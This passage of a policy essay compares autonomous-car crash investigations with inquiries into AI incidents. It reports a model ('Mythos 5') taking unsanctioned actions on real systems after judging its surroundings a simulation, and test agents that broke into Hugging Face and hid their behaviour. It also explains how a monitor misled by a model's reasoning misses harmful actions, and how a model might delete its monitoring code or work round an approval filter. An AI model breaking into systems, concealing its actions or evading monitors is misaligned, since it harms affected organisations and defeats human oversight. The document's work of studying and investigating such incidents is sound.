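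The investigators reached this view partly by experiment. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw, just as one might simulate a car running a red light with one detail of the scene altered. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given single pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

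A single run can also be misleading. An internal research model stopped partway through a run after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from the same record, it continued in most of the runs.

Some of the background resembles what crash investigators find. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to touch. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it ships with its public models, as is standard in security tests, where they would keep raising alarms. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. Uber's engineers may have faced a similar choice, between caution and a smoother ride.

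Anthropic could also search its training data, which was not possible with any of the public crash records, but it still found no single cause. Milder forms of the biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to be rewarding it directly. Many of the training environments were simulations, which may have contributed by making "this is a simulation" a good guess most of the time. The mistake would then resemble the Waymo crash with the towed pickup, where the direction a vehicle faced had nearly always been a good guide to where it was going.

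These incidents are hard to classify by the test used for the cars. Anthropic would plainly have rejected the behaviour if it had seen it beforehand, but nobody has shown that the training called for it. The incidents support the fourth premise better than most of the crashes do, because the tests and the monitoring both had gaps.

### Tests and safeguards

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal a problem this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In a hazard-based test, testers would start from a harm, such as a model damaging a real system during an exercise, and work back to the conditions that could allow it. An accidental internet connection is one obvious condition, and testers could have thought of it without predicting biased reasoning.

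Hazard lists are never complete, however, and ordinary conformity checks catch many faults. The fourth premise is also too strong if it means that such checks always miss these gaps. Once someone has identified a hazard, a test for it can be added to the specification, as the new federal braking standard does for stopped cars at highway speed. In practice, it matters whether anyone has the job of adding hazards before they cause an accident.

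An independent safeguard can help with hazards no one listed, but only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it protects. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's actions along with its written reasoning. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

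A monitor can reduce risk much less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the model it oversees. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one harmful run in ten. If the two failures are independent, one run in 1,000 is harmful and undetected. If instead the reasoning that misleads the model also misleads the monitor nine times in ten, the rate is nine in 1,000, almost as high as with no monitor.

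Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic tested the monitors on cases it already knew about. A human watcher would have been a weak substitute, since the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and people monitor machines badly even over much shorter periods.

### Systems that might act strategically

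Nothing in the crash records suggests that a car tried to deceive anyone. Uber's software did not drive more carefully because investigators were watching, and Ford's did not hide its confidence scores. The cars also had no apparent means of planning a deception, so these cases can't show whether a more capable system would deceive its overseers.

Evidence on whether AI systems hide their behavior has to come from general models, and so far it is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, drawing on a METR report, wrote that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

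Whether a harmful act was deliberate affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. The deletion looks the same whether the model was confused or meant to escape monitoring. A simple filter that asks a person to approve destructive actions should be enough if the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will look for a way round the filter.

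*Model Incrimination* proposes a way to tell apart the possible explanations for a model's behavior. Investigators read the model's reasoning to find candidate explanations, then change its environment to test each one. They never know the true cause for certain, so they look for separate experiments that point to the same answer. Crash investigators do something similar when they compare logs, video and physical damage. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem crash investigators don't have to allow for with cars.

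### Finding out that something happened

A company can investigate an incident only if it learns of it, and carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators got in touch. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the partial-automation crashes reported to NHTSA up to December 2025, and it learned of most of those crashes from data that its cars sent. The NTSB suspects that other makers' totals are low partly because those companies don't hear about their crashes.

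In an April 2026 letter, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, crash notification and data recording in new cars with partial automation. It wanted each car to notify its manufacturer of any crash that meets the federal reporting criteria, and to record whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or had blocked an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

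Those records would answer basic questions, such as whether the automation was on. They would be less useful for finding a mismatch between design and intent, because a system that works as designed has no faults to record. In Tempe, the most informative entries were the software's classifications of Elaine Herzberg and its predictions of her path, and the NTSB's minimum list includes neither. Records can also be too brief or hard to read. Ford's module in Philadelphia kept only two seconds from before the crash, and reading the driver-monitoring data required a special tool from Ford's supplier.

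AI developers have also been slow to notice incidents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff came across in August while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used a Claude model to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious.

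For a general AI system, the counterpart of the Tempe log is the full transcript, including the instructions, every action and its result, and the model's written reasoning. Investigators also need the exact version of the model so that they can rerun it. That would be a more detailed record than any car in these cases kept, but it would still not reliably show why the model acted, as Anthropic found between July and September.

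METR has proposed that outside investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, the developer could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The access that outsiders have actually had is narrower, and the companies set the terms:

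- METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, which beSpacific (2026) republished, involved three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. Earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.
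- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

METR has also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with wide access and an initial term of eight weeks. It does not appear to have published the results as of early December 2026.

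The response to a separate incident was closer to how the NTSB works. In nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside another independent report. Because the institute had run the tests, the public could learn of the incident without depending on the developer.

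### Reporting duties and auditors

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, both require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines to the EU requirement.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model |
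| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code says 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside California's definition, since there is no sign that they injured anyone and the company found no deception. The EU's definition is broader, but whether a break-in counts as serious harm to property is a matter of judgement. Both laws depend mainly on harm that has already happened, much as NHTSA's crash order depends on physical impact. Under such rules, a near miss may go unreported even though it can reveal the same flaw as a disaster.

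The United States has no equivalent federal law. OpenAI has already used the EU's reporting procedure for an incident involving a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A US bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Ted Lieu's office. Another bill would require developers to remain able to shut a model down and, according to DW, to preserve forensic records. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a shared database so that companies can learn from each other's incidents.

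Under mandatory reporting, a developer can reduce its number of reports by making its models safer, by searching less thoroughly for problems, or by inadvertently training its models to avoid detection. Regulators who see only the total cannot tell which has happened. The crash order has a milder version of this problem, since the carmaker that collects the most data looks the worst.

DW reports that six US lawmakers from both parties have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to submit them for independent security audits. A new official in the Commerce Department would accredit and oversee the auditors.

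An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, which would have been valuable at Uber, where supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings of their operators. But an auditor who confirmed that action suppression worked as written would have found nothing wrong. Unless auditors must also question the design, audits will have the weakness in the fourth premise. If companies also choose and pay their auditors, the public will have reason to want the underlying evidence, as it did with the inquiry that Cruise commissioned.

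### An investigator for AI incidents

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They say that, to their knowledge, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Under their proposal, an investigation would open only when clear triggers were met and would cover only the incident, one agency would have priority, and the law would protect some confidential information.

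There are reasonable arguments against it. The people who understand these models best mostly work for the developers, and a government agency would struggle to match their pay. Investigators would hold information that competitors and hostile states would like to steal. A slow official inquiry might describe a model that its maker had already replaced. Developers might also record less, or search less hard for problems, if their findings could lead to a federal investigation. And Arnold and Llerena themselves write that "the harms have been limited" so far.

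The NTSB's example partly answers several of these concerns. The board can borrow expertise from the companies involved and protect their trade secrets, and because its reports cannot be used as evidence in civil suits, companies have less reason to fear being candid. Its findings can also stay useful after the software changes. The board reported on the BlueCruise crashes two years after they happened, when Ford already had newer software, but its findings about driver monitoring apply to other makers' cars as well. Limited harm so far is a better reason to start with a small agency than to wait, since evidence about an incident can disappear if no one has a duty to preserve it.

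The harder problem is getting an investigation's recommendations adopted. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that cars with automated controls record the data needed to understand a crash. NHTSA planned to begin work on a rule about such data, then dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB judged the response to its 2017 recommendations unacceptable, closed them and issued new ones, but NHTSA can decline those too. The EU, by contrast, has required new models of car to record the status of their safety systems since July 2022.
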